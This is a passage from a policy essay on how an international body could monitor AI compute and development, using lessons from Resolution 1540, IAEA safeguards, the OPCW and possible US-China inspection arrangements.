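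Chip sales records could provide a similar check on what states declare. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If its delivery records, traced through the firms that sell the chips, showed sales of a million chips in a year, and member states together declared 850,000, the monitor would know that 150,000 were unaccounted for before sending any inspectors. IAEA inspectors account for uranium in much the same way.

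Finding the missing chips would be harder. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* describes American interest in location verification, which helps regulators determine where a chip is. By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Location checks could reveal a chip in the wrong country, but they would not show what its user was computing, so a monitor would still need billing records or access to the site.

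The governments that supply outside evidence also choose what to supply. Baker notes that the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites. American agencies and companies would have far more to tell an AI monitoring body about Chinese data centres than their Chinese counterparts would about American ones. The tips might also be wrong, as American claims about Iraq's weapons were in 2003. A sensible rule would require a second, independent source before the body accused a government, and give that government a chance to explain the evidence. This would slow the body down and stop it from acting on some true tips.

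### Findings by name

The 1540 Committee publishes global totals, which spare governments with weak records from embarrassment. This would not work for AI, because with two leading countries everyone would know which government had caused a fall in coverage. An AI monitoring body would have to name states or publish nothing informative.

An AI monitoring body could publish one of three findings for each state or company, without ranking them: outside records match the declaration, there is a difference that nobody has explained, or the state or company refused access. These findings are easier to defend than a judgement about whether a country's AI policy is good.

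Experience with the Financial Action Task Force suggests that publicly naming governments can move them to pass laws. But some governments may accept visits only if the results stay private, as they mostly do at the Counter-Terrorism Committee. An AI body that promised to publish everything might receive few invitations, and one that needed consent to publish would end up with another set of confidential files. One compromise would give the government sixty days to answer a draft and put sensitive details in a confidential annex, but not let it veto the one-line finding.

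Some governments would still fear that declaring a site makes it a target, as Iran could argue after the strikes on its nuclear plants. This fear is less justified for the largest data centres, because researchers have already counted and measured them. Baker points out that nearly all states disclose where their civil nuclear facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

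### Help where there is a gap

Under Resolution 1540, a government had to know what it lacked before it could ask for help, and few asked. An AI body could instead assess a national regulator and then offer help with the weaknesses it found. A country might need staff who can interpret safety test results, or a secure way to receive incident reports. A year later, the body could check whether the regulator had used the help.

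But if the same people both assess governments and fund them, governments may exaggerate their gaps to get money or hide them to avoid a bad finding. The body could limit this by separating the two jobs, as many development banks separate lending from evaluation.

A larger limitation is that the United States and China need no help to write reports. Assistance would mainly strengthen controls on misuse in other countries. The two leaders would need a different incentive, such as confidence that the rival is keeping its word. Countries between these groups may want access to AI. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the OPCW support peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry, partly to give states a reason to join, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications. The Stimson Center found assistance under Resolution 1540 promising when it brought clear benefits for development.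 Sharing AI carries a risk that sharing radiation detectors does not, because some of what makes a model useful to a hospital may also make it useful to an attacker.

### Staff and money that members cannot withhold

The 1540 Committee has rarely filled all its expert posts. Because it decides by consensus, one member can keep a post empty by objecting to a candidate or delaying the decision.

An AI body's founding text could instead let the director appoint staff from a published shortlist, with each appointment standing unless two-thirds of members objected within thirty days. The OPCW's executive council already takes most decisions by a two-thirds majority. A reserve list of outside specialists would also help. According to the Arms Control Association, the 1540 Committee considered a list in 2011 that would include former members of its own staff.

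A small annual charge on AI chips could fund the body. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Charging $10 a year for each would raise $171 million, about 55 times the 1540 Committee's direct budget in 2011, and would add little to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Members could not delay the work by disputing their contributions. But on current figures, about 71 per cent of the money would come from five American companies that the body would monitor. If governments collected the charge, the US government could still withhold most of the money.

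Russia has argued that experts who act without members' approval may promote standards that nobody agreed to. The concern also applies to an AI monitoring body, whose experts would often come from the few companies with the relevant skills and might return to them. Fixed terms and a published record of each inspector's past employers would reduce the danger, though they might also shrink an already small pool of applicants. Wasil and colleagues think technical specialists may prefer a body with a positive scientific mission to one that only polices others.

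### A scope that can change

The 1540 Committee's members took about three years to agree on a voluntary guide, and an AI body that worked this slowly would soon be monitoring the wrong things.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations can quickly become outdated because the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, but at that rate, computing power would grow by the same factor of ten in about twenty months. The AI Act allows officials to update the number but does not contain a formula for doing so.

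Simply raising the threshold could also exclude dangerous models, because developers are learning to build capable models with fewer resources. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, for example, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI. A monitor could scrutinize any model that had a very large training run, passed a test for a dangerous ability, or caused a serious incident. Tests and incidents are harder to count than operations, and developers would dispute them more often.

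Someone also has to be able to update the control lists. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has impeded updates to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, and how other members have adopted controls outside the arrangement. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can amend its technical annexes faster, without the ratifications that an ordinary treaty change requires. They used this process to add Novichok agents to the controlled chemicals, but the change took effect only in June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury poisoning.

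An AI agreement would need an even shorter process. A technical panel could propose a change that took effect after ninety days unless a set number of members objected. Governments would have good reason to hesitate, because they would be accepting obligations before seeing them. They might agree more readily if the panel could change only what developers must report, and new restrictions on development still needed a vote.

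### What happens after a violation

The Stimson Center, drawing lessons from Resolution 1540 for rules on cyberspace, concludes that governments need to discuss and spell out the possible consequences of breaking those rules. For AI, the list of consequences should probably start small. A missed deadline could lead to a public notice, an unexplained discrepancy to an inspection, and a refused inspection to a loss of benefits.

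The body should not have to go through the Security Council for any of this, given how the Iranian case ended. The OPCW can suspend a member's privileges without the Council, but it did not suspend Syria's until April 2021, more than seven years after Syria joined. The suspension did not settle the dispute over Syria's chemical weapons.

Chips seem to give the United States more leverage over China, which still depends on foreign technology. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main domestic chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, so it can hardly threaten to withhold them. It could instead offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, and reimpose them if China broke the agreement. Many American politicians would oppose this because it would give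 a rival more compute at the start.

No foreign government has a similar hold over the United States. If an American company refused inspectors, the most effective penalty would have to come from American law, as a fine large enough to change the calculation in the inspection model. The agreement could require each member to pass such a law, but other members would depend on American courts and officials to apply it. China could respond to a violation mainly by ending inspections in China, which would leave both sides with less information.

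### Starting soft or starting with checks

An AI monitoring body could begin with requests and cooperation, win over as many governments as possible, and add powers later. Resolution 1540 is good evidence that this approach can win support, since many of its early critics came to back it, but poor evidence that powers can be added later. In *Combating proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*, Shirazyan calls the story a cautionary tale because the choices that won this support were hard to reverse.

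Other monitoring bodies did become stronger. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed a weaker one. Inspections at first covered only research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

| Arrangement | Outside checks at the start | What happened later |
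|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Inspectors at agreed facilities | Wider access from 1997 |
| American and Soviet missile treaties | Satellites | Inspections on the ground from the late 1980s |
| Financial Action Task Force | Assessors from other members | Public lists from 2000 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Still no inspectors after 50 years |
| Resolution 1540 | None | Still no inspectors after 22 years |

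In every arrangement that later gained stronger powers, someone other than the reporting government examined the evidence from the start. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and governments that allowed outside checks early on may simply have been more willing to accept stronger ones later. Still, the pattern suggests that starting small is safer for an AI body than starting without any outside checks. Inspectors notice what they cannot see and can ask for wider access, as the IAEA did after Iraq, while a body that only collects reports may never learn what it is missing.

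Waiting for stronger powers also carries risks. The IAEA's members approved their new protocol six years after the exposure of Iraq's weapons programme. If the compute used in frontier training kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years. Governments might also not agree to stronger powers until after the kind of disaster that monitoring was supposed to prevent.

The alternative is to insist on verification from the start. Verification gives honest members some assurance that others are also complying, which Baker considers necessary for an agreement to last. Nuclear history offers some support for this approach. The strongest system in each category Baker studied has had no known major failure, though undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Weaker systems repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities.

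Insisting on reliable verification can also leave a treaty without any. In 2001 the American ambassador Donald Mahley rejected the draft inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because a determined government could still have hidden work at sites it had not declared. He was probably right about the weakness, but the convention still has no inspectors. Opponents could make the same objection to AI inspections, since the secure chips that would make them reliable will not be in wide use for years.

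The Stimson Center's study of cyberspace is a useful test of the soft approach because many of the same conditions apply there. UN members have agreed on broad norms for behaviour online, but not on what a state must do to show that it follows them. The Center concludes from Resolution 1540 that governments need funding, help with reporting, and a link between security and their own development goals. It also sees regional coordinators as a way to work around members who block agreement in New York.

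These are good suggestions for a country that lacks trained staff. They would help less with a state that runs hacking operations, because it already has the skills and benefits from secrecy. Regional coordinators could similarly help thirty ministries write rules on AI misuse, but they would have little influence over the work of a frontier developer in California or Beijing.

AI monitoring may therefore need two arrangements. Any state could join a cooperative network on misuse, like the one around Resolution 1540, while the United States and China began a small programme of mutual checks. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that already has the legal authority to expand, so that governments can close its gaps quickly when they want to. The US-China agreement could make expansion the default. If it began with checks on three data centres in each country, for example, the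 number could rise every year unless both governments agreed to stop it. Under the 1540 Committee's rules, by contrast, a single objection can block a change. The two governments would foresee the increase in checks, and might refuse to sign or insist on a right to withdraw.

They would also have to agree on what equal treatment means. Inspecting three sites in each country would cover all the Chinese data centres in the world's top 60, but only a small part of American capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's new data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If both countries instead opened the same share of their compute, American companies would have to let inspectors check far more chips than Chinese companies would, and Congress would probably object.
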